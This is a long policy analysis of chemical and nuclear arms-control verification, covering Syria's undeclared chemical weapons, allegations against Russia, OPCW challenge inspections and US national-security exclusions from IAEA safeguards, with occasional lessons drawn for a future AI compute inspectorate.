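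Acton is right about the first finding, and Carlson about what should follow it. Inspectors can report that a site is missing from the declaration without saying why. Their governing body can then consider intent when it chooses a response, relying on things inspectors can observe, such as forged records and refused visits. But it can also use this discretion to delay. Carlson thinks Iran was clearly non-compliant in 2003, but the board took three more years to say so, partly because it feared that Iran would stop cooperating.

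The IAEA's rules also reduce the need to prove a purpose. Its agreements cover diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Once inspectors show that a state failed to declare something significant and that its use may not be peaceful, the state must explain it. The board must still take a reasonable explanation seriously, and the usual standard is whether diversion is more likely than not.

This rule would be harder to apply to AI. A secret uranium enrichment plant has few innocent explanations, but a government could have many lawful reasons for refusing to explain a classified computing job. If inspectors treated every such refusal as suspicious, they would suspect most governments with advanced militaries. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by making any unreported training run a violation, whatever the model was for. A government could then keep the model's purpose secret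 but would have to disclose how much computing was used to train it.

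## Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

Under President Bashar al-Assad, Syria's national authority concealed chemical weapons from the OPCW by leaving them out of its declaration. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and a new authority has since tried to complete the declaration without knowing everything the old one omitted.

### What Syria declared

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month. On 27 September, the UN Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council both adopted decisions aimed at eliminating its chemical weapons program.

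Syria declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons program. The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014, and the states that received them destroyed them all. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, according to the OPCW Director-General's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). This removed many dangerous chemicals, but the inspectors were working from a list that Assad's government had written.

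Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syrian forces attacked civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017. The declared chemicals had left the country three years earlier, so the sarin must have come either from an undeclared stock or from new production. Either would have broken the Convention. The chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 is weaker evidence that the declaration was incomplete, because chlorine has many ordinary uses and a state may lawfully own it.

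### How inspectors tested the declaration

The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team had been checking Syria's declaration since 2014. The team interviewed people who had worked in the program, asked for documents, took samples, and compared each new answer with what Syria had said before.

Suppose a state declares that it bought 100 tonnes of an ingredient for sarin, used 60 and has 20 left. When inspectors ask about the missing 20, the state amends its declaration to say that it used them in tests. The inspectors then ask for the test logs, which cover only five tonnes. They now know that the state's account is wrong somewhere, but the state could have made the other 15 tonnes into weapons, dumped them or sold them abroad, or it may never have bought them.

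In August 2025, inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in Syria and found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). A result like this proves that the barrels contained a chemical agent, regardless of what was declared, but inspectors can get one only if they first learn where to dig.

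By May 2026, the OPCW had recorded 26 "outstanding issues" with Syria's chemical weapons declaration and resolved seven of them. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

Assad's national authority answered questions, and it kept changing its declaration. By 2021, discoveries by investigators had led to 17 amendments, and 20 issues were still open, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). One of these issues concerned an underground site that Syria had already declared, so inspectors doubted some of what was in the declaration as well as whether it was complete. In 2016, OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü complained that many of Syria's explanations were not technically plausible.

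Whether seventeen amendments are a sign of candor depends partly on whether the authority volunteered the information or waited until inspectors had found something. An honest authority with poor records would also have to correct itself. But a state that admits only what inspectors can already prove reveals very little with each amendment, and it learns from their questions how much they know.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, to declare any chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve all outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. According to al-bab, it cooperated even less after the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights in 2021.

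### A government that had to ask inspectors what it owned

After Assad fell, the new government promised to dismantle whatever remained of the program. But it told the OPCW that it did not know enough to identify what the old government had not declared. For most of 2025 it had no national authority, and Qatar represented its interests at the OPCW. Syria reported in late October that it had set up a new one.

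The OPCW had information that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the program. They included military facilities, airfields and research centers, some of which might be damaged or dangerous to enter. Inspectors visited 20 locations, including some declared ones, between March 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, visiting 100 would take five years, even with the government's help.

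That help was slow to arrive. In October 2025, the OPCW requested copies of all relevant documents and interviews with named people from the old program. By late November, it had received only a few pages about two suspected sites and had interviewed none of the people. Judging by this response alone, an inspector might have thought the new authority was as uncooperative as the old one.

On 15 January 2026, Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. The total had passed 100,000 pages by November 2026, Syria's emergency minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the OPCW's annual conference, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The new government had just inherited a shattered state and may well have needed the months before the January handover to find the papers. If the OPCW had punished Syria for the delay in November 2025, it might not have received the boxes.

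### Seventy-five missing cylinders

A military base near Aleppo showed that even a cooperative authority may control little. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from Assad's time told the OPCW that the base held 75 undeclared gas cylinders and storage containers for precursors, the chemicals used to make agents. Such cylinders can themselves be weapons. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one such cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, in an attack that injured 35 people.

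In 2025, the inspectors and the Syrian authorities agreed to postpone the visit to the base because nobody could guarantee the inspectors' safety there. The OPCW advised the national authority to safeguard the items where they were. On 4 January 2026, Syria sent the information the inspectors needed for a safe visit, and they arrived on 27 January.

The inspectors found 14 large storage containers, all empty. Officials from the national authority told them, with the base commander present, that the cylinders were gone and that the officials did not know where. The next day, the Syrian authorities said that somebody had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. On 29 January, the inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from gas cylinders. The OPCW's Director-General gave this account in March in the *Opening Statement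 by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

If those dates are right, the cylinders had been gone for 11 days when Syria sent its information for the visit, and for 34 days when the inspectors arrived. The authority may not have known they were missing. It admitted the loss as soon as the inspectors reached the base, and the army command opened an investigation. If the authority had wanted to hide the cylinders, finding another security reason to postpone the visit would have been easier than bringing inspectors to an empty storeroom.

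However, officials who had learned of the loss a week earlier and were afraid to report it might have acted the same way that day. Syria later shared preliminary findings, but in late May it was still investigating. The evidence suggests that the officials did not know about the loss, but it does not rule out a cover-up at a lower level, for example by officers at the base who did not want inspectors to examine the cylinders.

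The OPCW lost evidence and may never be able to confirm that there were 75 cylinders, what they had held, or whether all of them went to the scrapyard. Syria was legally responsible for its army, but its national authority did not control the base, so the authority may have been unable to follow the OPCW's advice to safeguard the cylinders.

An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if it heard about an undeclared computing cluster on a military base. Five months passed between the tip about the cylinders and the visit, and an army could remove racks of chips in far less time. Asking the national authority to guard the cluster would help only if the army obeyed the authority. The evidence would be safer if inspectors could immediately seal the building or put a camera on it, but they would need the army's permission for that too.

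### The discoveries of 2026

The search paused on 17 March 2026, when the OPCW's staff left Syria because of the regional fighting that had begun with the US-Israeli war against Iran. Its teams returned once security improved, and in early May one of them visited several high-priority undeclared locations in the coastal north and the center of the country.

The inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, the OPCW reported that month. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

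Syrian officials had helped to prepare the search. They had been discussing visits to suspected sites near the coastal city of Latakia with the OPCW since October 2025, and Syrian reconnaissance teams had visited two places suspected of holding undeclared weapons and given the OPCW their reports. Under Assad, the national authority had known more than the inspectors and used that knowledge against them. The new authority knew less than Assad's had, but it could help the inspectors by sending people to look at suspected sites.

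After the May find, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two storage facilities for what it had found. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described these additions to the Security Council in September, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

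In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to the Convention's third category, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons. Empty bombs are much less dangerous than full ones, but states must still declare them. The bombs also suggest that chemical agents may be unaccounted for, since a government that builds chemical bombs presumably has, or plans to have, agents to fill them.

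On 24 November 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, told its members that a team had found what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons earlier that month. She praised the Syrian government but described the work as unfinished. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported her remarks for Syria's state news agency, which has an obvious interest in the praise. Flatoff reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, had said in May that he did not believe Syria would ever be able to produce a "100-percent accurate declaration".

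### Why inspectors did not find the weapons earlier

Inspectors detected inconsistencies in Syria's declaration for a decade, but these did not show where the undeclared weapons were, and inspectors found them only after the government changed. Their work under Assad still forced Syria to amend its declaration and kept the OPCW from certifying a false one as complete. When the government fell, inspectors already had a list of questions for its former experts.

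After December 2024, inspectors gained access to military sites, people from the old program began to talk, and the government handed over documents. Former insiders gave the tip about the Aleppo cylinders, which suggests that interviews matter a great deal, but the published evidence does not show which of these changes led to the May find. Even with these changes, the find came about 17 months after Assad's fall.

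Better instruments would therefore have helped inspectors only at the places they entered, and Assad's government had a large say in which places those were. Syria does not show that inspectors can never find a hidden weapon while a hostile government is in power. It is a single case, and its civil war made visits dangerous and gave the government a ready excuse to refuse them.

Other governments may have known more than the inspectors. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities", so it evidently thought it knew where some of them were. If it was right, sharing that information earlier could have helped the OPCW, though it might have exposed an Israeli source. According to Katoub, the bombing made the later search harder.

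Syria's new government has also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the program, including senior military, political and technical officials. Victims have waited a long time to see such suspects tried. But inspectors need some of them as witnesses, and a chemist who expects to go to prison has less reason to reveal an undiscovered site.

An AI inspectorate could likewise discover that chips were missing from a state's declaration, not know where to look for them, and spend years receiving new explanations. It would also have less physical evidence. Buried barrels in Syria still held traces of chemical agents years later, whereas a room that once housed a secret training run may show no sign of it after the machines are removed. Former staff and company records would then matter even more than they did in Syria.

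### Russia's complaint about politics

Russia, which fought on Assad's side, argued for years that the OPCW's Secretariat, the staff who carry out inspections, had politicized the Syrian file. Assad's government similarly warned of growing division in the organization and "an unprecedented state of polarization" in a statement to the Executive Council (Syrian Arab Republic, 2024). In a statement on Syria at the UN, the UAE also stressed that the OPCW should remain technical so that its files would not become political.

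Russia's complaint could mean that the Secretariat was wrong about Syria's declaration, or that the OPCW treated Syria more harshly than other states. The discoveries of 2026 answer the first charge, because they showed that the declaration was incomplete, as the Secretariat had maintained. The new government has strong reasons to blame Assad, so its word alone would be weak evidence, but OPCW inspectors were at the sites where the munitions turned up. The discoveries do not prove that the Secretariat was right about who carried out each attack, which depends on separate evidence.

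The second charge, of unequal treatment, is partly true. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria but none for any other country. The Director-General acknowledged in March 2026 that extending the mandate would take a separate decision in each case. But the member states created it in 2018, so any complaint about unequal treatment should go mainly to them.

The Secretariat informed every member state about the missing cylinders on 4 February 2026, eight days after its inspectors arrived at the base. The Director-General said that the Executive Council's 2013 decision on Syria obliged him to share the information. The disclosure counts against the claim that the Secretariat had been pursuing a campaign against Assad, because such a campaign would have given it good reason to protect the government that replaced him.

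## Russia's alleged chemical weapons program and the challenge inspection

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Russia had never declared any Novichok. Several governments concluded that it had kept a secret program while inspectors watched it destroy the declared weapons.

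The inspectors had shown that Russia's list was correct, but not that it was complete. A hundred kilograms of nerve agent kept off the list would have equalled 0.00025 percent of the declared tonnage. In Syria, inspectors found the missing weapons after the government fell. Russia's government is still in power, so outsiders have had to base their case on where chemicals turned up.

### Chemicals found and culprits named

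A state that suspects a chemical attack on its territory can ask the OPCW for technical help. Inspectors collect samples or receive them from the state, and approved laboratories identify the chemical. The OPCW has no mandate outside Syria to identify who used it.

In Salisbury, the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent and found it to be very pure. This suggests a skilled chemist with good equipment, which is consistent with a state laboratory but does not identify the state. Britain blamed Russian intelligence agents. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle that the attackers had used and thrown away. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, made for the British government, reports that in December 2025 an independent inquiry found Russia responsible for her death. The case against Russia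 therefore rests on British evidence about the attackers as well as on the chemistry.

Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition leader, collapsed on a flight from Siberia in August 2020 and recovered in a Berlin hospital. At Germany's request, the OPCW took samples of his blood and urine. Its laboratories found a nerve agent that was not on the Convention's list of controlled chemicals but was closely related to the Novichoks that were. Western governments blamed the Russian state. Because the attack had happened inside Russia, the OPCW could test Navalny but not the places where he might have been poisoned.

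Navalny returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, they said the poison's presence was "conclusively confirmed" and poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. They blamed Russia because it had held Navalny prisoner and, in their view, nobody else had the means and the motive.

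The five governments based this conclusion on their own investigations, not on OPCW tests. Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Convention. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, rejected that reading in March 2026, because any poison used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whether natural or synthetic. His answer settled a legal question but did not confirm what was in the samples. The OPCW may be better able to test such claims in future if a planned network of laboratories for analyzing toxins from living things is set up. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records British support for the network.

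Germany drew a much broader conclusion. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, Korczynski (2026) argued that Navalny's death showed Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons program, in addition to Novichok. His claim goes further than the evidence he cited. Chemists have made epibatidine since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller, and Arias described it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX, so a murderer would need very little. If Russian officials obtained a small amount to kill Navalny, Russia broke the Convention. But a program implies continuing research or production, and one death is weak evidence of that. Governments may know more than they have published. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russians over the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив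 санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026).

In Ukraine, the OPCW has confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, after three technical visits. Police may use CS, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* reported that the first confirmed samples came from a grenade and from soil in a trench near the front line, and that the OPCW did not name Russia when it announced the result. The United States (2025) told the Executive Council that one of its own laboratories had found CS and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent, in a mask filter from Ukraine. Arias mentions only CS in his account of the three visits.

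In November 2026, Ukraine published its own investigation of a single attack from September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, that investigators say shows a drone dropping the gas grenade. Ukraine also traced grenades of that type from a state-owned Russian arms factory through a military arsenal to the front. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, Ukraine's foreign ministry said the OPCW had confirmed that the investigation met its standards. Sound procedures make the evidence more reliable, but the conclusion about Russia is still Ukraine's. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 similar attacks, and nobody has investigated most of them this closely.

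Even conclusive evidence that Russia used tear gas grenades in Ukraine would add little to the case that it has a secret chemical weapons program. A factory can lawfully make tear gas for the police, so the grenades would show that Russia misused a chemical it was allowed to own.

### The American finding and the Russian reply

The US government judges other states' compliance every year. The latest available edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" only for conduct that officials have determined breaks an agreement, and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. Congress also receives a separate report on chemical weapons, such as the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024).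 In an earlier edition of that report, officials certified that Russia was in noncompliance over Salisbury, according to The Washington Times (2020). Under the department's definitions, that is a finding of violation.

The U.S. State Department's *Russia Spreads Disinformation to Cover Up Its Use of Chemical Weapons* also asserts that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program". This was still the American assessment in February 2026, according to FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that wants tougher penalties for Russia. The department keeps some of its evidence in classified annexes, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it concerns production. The OPCW has identified chemicals in these cases and left the accusations to governments, so the FDD brief is wrong to credit it with finding an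 ongoing Russian program.

Russia denies all the accusations. Vladimir Tarabrin, its representative at the OPCW, called them "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated" in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Korczynski told the Council that Russia's delegation had blamed Western secret services for poisoning Navalny, which would contradict Russia's long-held position that he died of natural causes.

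Tarabrin accuses Ukraine in return. RIA Novosti reported in July 2026 that Russia had given the OPCW information about Ukrainian attacks with chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April. In March, according to TASS, Tarabrin had claimed that Russian troops found abandoned laboratories where Ukrainians made toxic chemicals in a "semi-artisanal way".

Russia asked the OPCW in July 2025 to send a technical team. Eight months later, they were still discussing legal and technical aspects of the request. A Russian official could reasonably complain about the delay, since inspectors had by then made three visits at Ukraine's invitation. One difficulty may be that some of the alleged attacks took place in occupied Ukraine, where accepting Moscow's invitation could look like accepting its claim to the territory. Until somebody independent tests the Russian evidence, these accusations have the same status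 as Ukraine's did in May 2024, when the OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated".

Russia also argues that the OPCW has no right to identify the users of chemical weapons (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025). But under the Convention, Russia's accusers can ask the OPCW to inspect a site in Russia, which does not require it to name a culprit.

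### How a challenge inspection works

Any party to the Convention may request a challenge inspection, whether or not it was attacked, but the OPCW's staff cannot start one. The request must identify the site, the rule the state may have broken, and the grounds for suspicion.

A state can try something milder first. Under Article IX of the Convention, it can ask the Executive Council to put questions to the suspected state, which then has ten days to answer. Germany and Britain chose this route after the epibatidine announcement. But a state may skip the questions and request an inspection immediately, and the timetable is then short:

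| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team enters the country | The Director-General tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Within 24 hours of the team's arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The state brings the team to the boundary |
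| Within 108 hours of arrival | The state gives the team access inside the requested boundary |

With the minimum notice, a state could have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more. To discourage the state from emptying the site in the meantime, the Convention says it must start, within 12 hours of the team's arrival, to record the vehicles that leave. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can also check departing vehicles, except personal cars, but they may not search people.

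Five days may be too short to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a laboratory. Inspectors would find much less evidence under an AI agreement with the same timetable, because engineers could delete a model in minutes, send a copy abroad over a network, or carry one out on a small drive. The chips would be harder to move, so inspectors might still learn how much computing power the site had.

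The inspectors and the state negotiate managed access inside the boundary. The state may cover equipment, put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and limit sample analysis to checking for relevant chemicals. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The Convention allows a state to protect its national security during an inspection, but not to use that protection to conceal a violation.

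The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41, vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If the Council is divided or acts too slowly, the inspection goes ahead. Russia would probably struggle to get 31 votes, since it won only 46 from the entire OPCW membership when it failed to regain a Council seat in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

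### Why nobody has requested one

By late November 2026, no state was publicly known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. That month, 34 countries and the EU called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for the gas attacks in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Identifying them would not by itself give inspectors access to a Russian laboratory.

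Governments seldom explain inaction, so their reasons for not requesting a challenge inspection are partly guesswork. One plausible reason is that they fear inspectors would find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a Russian institute makes nerve agents, and thinks inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding proof if it did. If they found nothing, the government should still be about 74 percent sure. But Russia would present the result as proof of its innocence, and many other governments might accept that.

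Britain's and Germany's responses to the Novichok attacks fit this explanation. Each country's own laboratory had identified the type of poison before the government asked the OPCW to test samples, so the government could be fairly confident of the result. A government that had inspectors sent to a Russian institute would have no such assurance about what they would find.

Fear of retaliation explains the lack of requests less well than fear that inspectors would find nothing. Russia could respond to a request by demanding an inspection of a British or American defense laboratory, which those governments might prefer to avoid. But Ukraine, which Russia is already attacking, has not requested an inspection either. Russia claims that Ukraine has a chemical weapons program, yet it has not requested an inspection there. It might also fear that inspectors would find nothing, especially if it doubts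 its own accusations.

Governments may also want to protect their intelligence sources. If only a few people know about a secret laboratory, asking to inspect it could expose an informant. But the United States and Britain have already sanctioned Russian defense ministry scientific centers over chemical weapons, so they could ask to inspect those centers without revealing a new suspicion.

Fear that inspectors would find nothing therefore seems the best explanation for the reluctance to request a challenge inspection. Secrecy adds to that fear, because a government that withholds its best intelligence has to send inspectors to a less promising site, where they are more likely to find nothing.

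FDD's brief nevertheless urges governments to seek inspections of suspect Russian facilities and to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses. A refusal would help the accusers because it would be a clear breach, whether or not they could prove what was inside. But Russia could admit the inspectors if it believed that five days were enough to clean a laboratory.

### The American president's power to refuse

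The United States' Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 provides in section 307 (22 U.S.C. 6727) that the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national-security interests. The President is supposed to use this power consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the section does not require anyone else's approval.

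The Convention obliges every party to permit a challenge inspection. A party may cite national security to cover a machine, but not to turn the inspectors away. At least 31 governments must agree that a request is improper to stop it under the Convention, whereas the American statute lets the US president alone block an inspection in the United States, even if the request is proper.

The United States would break the Convention if the President used Section 307 to block a valid challenge inspection, because a state cannot use its own law to escape a treaty. The section therefore gives the President permission to obstruct inspectors rather than a national-security exclusion. A defender of the statute could reply that the Convention takes account of constitutional limits on searches, and that American law requires a warrant for a challenge inspection when a site's owner refuses consent. But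 a judge decides whether to issue that warrant, and the requirement protects the owner from an unreasonable search, whereas Section 307 lets the government protect itself.

No president is publicly known to have used it. The State Department maintained in its 2025 report that the United States had fully declared its chemical weapons and was meeting its obligations under the Convention. That may well be true, but other states would have trouble checking it at any site the President chose to close.

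The statute also makes it awkward for the United States to demand an inspection in Russia. If Russia requested one in return, the President would have to admit the inspectors or publicly refuse them, and a refusal would give Russia an excuse to refuse too. An AI agreement could have the same weakness, however strict its inspection rules, if a leading AI power passed a similar law when it ratified the agreement.

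## National-security exclusions in nuclear safeguards

The United States can keep nuclear inspectors away from a site without breaking its agreements with the IAEA, because they contain a national-security exclusion. Britain has a similar right and publishes a yearly account of the material it withdraws from safeguards. Both countries admit nuclear inspectors by choice, as do China, France and Russia. By contrast, an American president who used Section 307 to block a valid chemical inspection would break the Chemical Weapons Convention.

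### Why five states owe no safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognizes those five countries as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards so that others can check the promise. The five made no such promise and may keep making plutonium for warheads, so proof that none of it came from their power stations would be of little use to other countries.

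Countries without nuclear weapons objected to this arrangement on commercial grounds. They feared that inspectors would gain access to their plants and interfere with their work while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped the burden, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008). In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by pledging to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear facilities except those excluded for national security. The offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the papers Secretary of State Colin Powell sent the president to seek Senate approval of a later nuclear agreement.

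Each of the five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed a voluntary offer agreement, which lets the state choose which civil facilities the IAEA may inspect. The IAEA then selects facilities from the state's list. These agreements cover "some or all" of the five states' peaceful nuclear activities, according to the *Voluntary Offer Agreement* page of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

### What the five offer and what the IAEA inspects

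Britain and the United States make all their civil facilities eligible, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. The most recent public counts for each state appear to be those for 2018, from a report by the IAEA (2019) to its governing board that the blog Arms Control Law posted:

| State | Facilities offered | Selected | Inspected | Inspections | Additional Protocol in force since |
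|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2002 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 2004 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2007 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 3 | 39 | 2004 |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2009 |
| Total | 417 | 11 | 9 | 70 | |

A state's list can be short enough to show that it left something off. France had 58 power reactors at 19 power stations that year, so its list of 17 facilities could not have covered them all. A long list, however, does not prove that a state left little off.

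The IAEA selected fewer than 3 percent of the eligible facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. It spent €4.6 million on safeguards in those states, compared with €17.0 million in Iran alone, where it carried out 385 inspections. This seems a sensible use of a small budget, because a few kilograms of plutonium missing from a country without nuclear weapons could be the start of an arsenal, whereas the five states already have arsenals.

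The selected facilities held 17 percent of all nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, measured in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. The total included about 87 tonnes of plutonium that had not been in a reactor since its separation (10,917 significant quantities of eight kilograms each). In the five states, inspectors spent 73 percent of their inspection days at three enrichment plants, which increase the proportion of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

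American companies have rarely faced a routine inspection. *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page last updated in December 2020, reports that more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities had gone onto the American list since 1980 and that the IAEA had inspected 12 of them. Another NRC page from the same month puts the number at 13, all inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. The one American facility that the IAEA inspected in 2018 was therefore presumably a government site. Four licensed facilities had to send the IAEA accounting data, a much lighter duty than receiving inspectors.

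All five states also have an Additional Protocol, which widens what a state declares to the IAEA and where inspectors may go. It lets inspectors make short-notice visits, known as complementary access, to check that declarations are correct and complete. In 2018 they made only two such visits in the five states, both in France. The United States accepted the full text of the IAEA's model protocol but added a national-security exclusion and a right to managed access on the same grounds.

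### The American exclusion

NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reproduces the two national-security additions, Articles 1.b and 1.c. Article 1.b requires the United States to apply the protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related locations or information. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access in the same cases instead of keeping inspectors out. Countries without nuclear weapons may use managed access for purposes such as protecting commercial secrets, but they have no equivalent right to use it for national security.

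The United States alone decides what qualifies for the exclusion, and the IAEA has no right of appeal. According to the State Department's analysis, which Powell enclosed with the protocol, the affected department or agency makes each decision, subject to the president's authority. In the same analysis, the State Department told senators that the United States would have undeclared nuclear material and activities outside both of its agreements, some of them at sites in its civil nuclear program, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts that this will be the case."

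Inspectors in Germany or Japan would be looking for undeclared nuclear material, but in the United States such material may be lawful, even in a building that otherwise does civil work. An inspector who found signs of it there would have to know whether the national-security exclusion applied before treating them as evidence of a violation.

### How the Pentagon decides what to leave out

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) sets out how military offices apply the exclusion. Suppose the Navy pays a company in Ohio to study a new way to enrich uranium for better submarine fuel. The protocol covers this research even if the company handles no uranium. The company would have to send its forms to the Commerce Department by 31 January.

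The Defense Department reviews the information before Congress or the IAEA receives it. An official called the Nuclear Treaty Manager passes it to the armed services and defense agencies, which have 60 calendar days to identify anything they want to exclude. If the Navy received the company's forms on the day they were due, it would have until about 1 April. The manager then sends the Commerce Department a combined list of what to leave out. Congress reviews the remaining declarations, and the United States must send its annual update to the IAEA by 15 May.

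The Navy could exclude the Ohio project even though the company owns the laboratory, because the exclusion also covers military programs that the department only funds. A similar rule for AI could cover a good deal of commercial work, since private laboratories hold defense contracts. The nuclear exclusion does not apply to US government property abroad, so the government has to arrange any protection there with the host country.

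The Navy leaves a project out of the declaration until it has enough information to decide whether the project is sensitive. This rule makes sense because the government can add a project to next year's declaration but cannot take back a secret that inspectors have already learned. However, the instruction sets no deadline for finding the missing information, so a project could stay off the declaration for years without anyone deciding that it was sensitive. The annual review at least gives officials a regular occasion to ask again.

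The list of facilities eligible for routine inspection goes through a similar review. The Energy Department and the NRC propose changes, and military offices again have 60 days to respond. The treaty manager tells the State Department and the agencies responsible which facilities to remove before the list goes to Congress for approval and then to the IAEA.

The department can exclude a purely civil facility from the list because of its location. For example, it can exclude a university reactor if visiting inspectors might see into an Army laboratory next door. If circumstances change, it can also remove a facility that the IAEA already inspects, either for a fixed period or indefinitely.

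During a visit, American officials try managed access before resorting to an exclusion. The officials who escort inspectors and negotiate with them form a host team, and its Defense Department members first look for another way to meet the inspectors' needs. If they conclude that managed access would not protect the secret, they withhold their agreement within the team, request an exclusion and refer the question to more senior officials. If the question cannot be settled before the protocol's deadline, the exclusion applies by default.

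This preference for managed access helps inspectors only at sites that the earlier review left on the list. Inspectors can't visit a site the department has excluded, so the department doesn't have to consider whether a curtain or a different route would have been enough. An official who wanted to avoid arguments with the host team would therefore do better to exclude a doubtful site early.

The department defines the exclusion very broadly, although the word "direct" in Article 1.b suggests a narrow one. The definition covers any current or former activity of the department associated with military or national-security capability, including training, maintenance and staffing. Taken alone, this would cover almost everything the armed forces do, but it has less effect in practice because an ordinary barracks has no nuclear work to declare. The definition's breadth matters most for research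 sites that have both civil and military customers.

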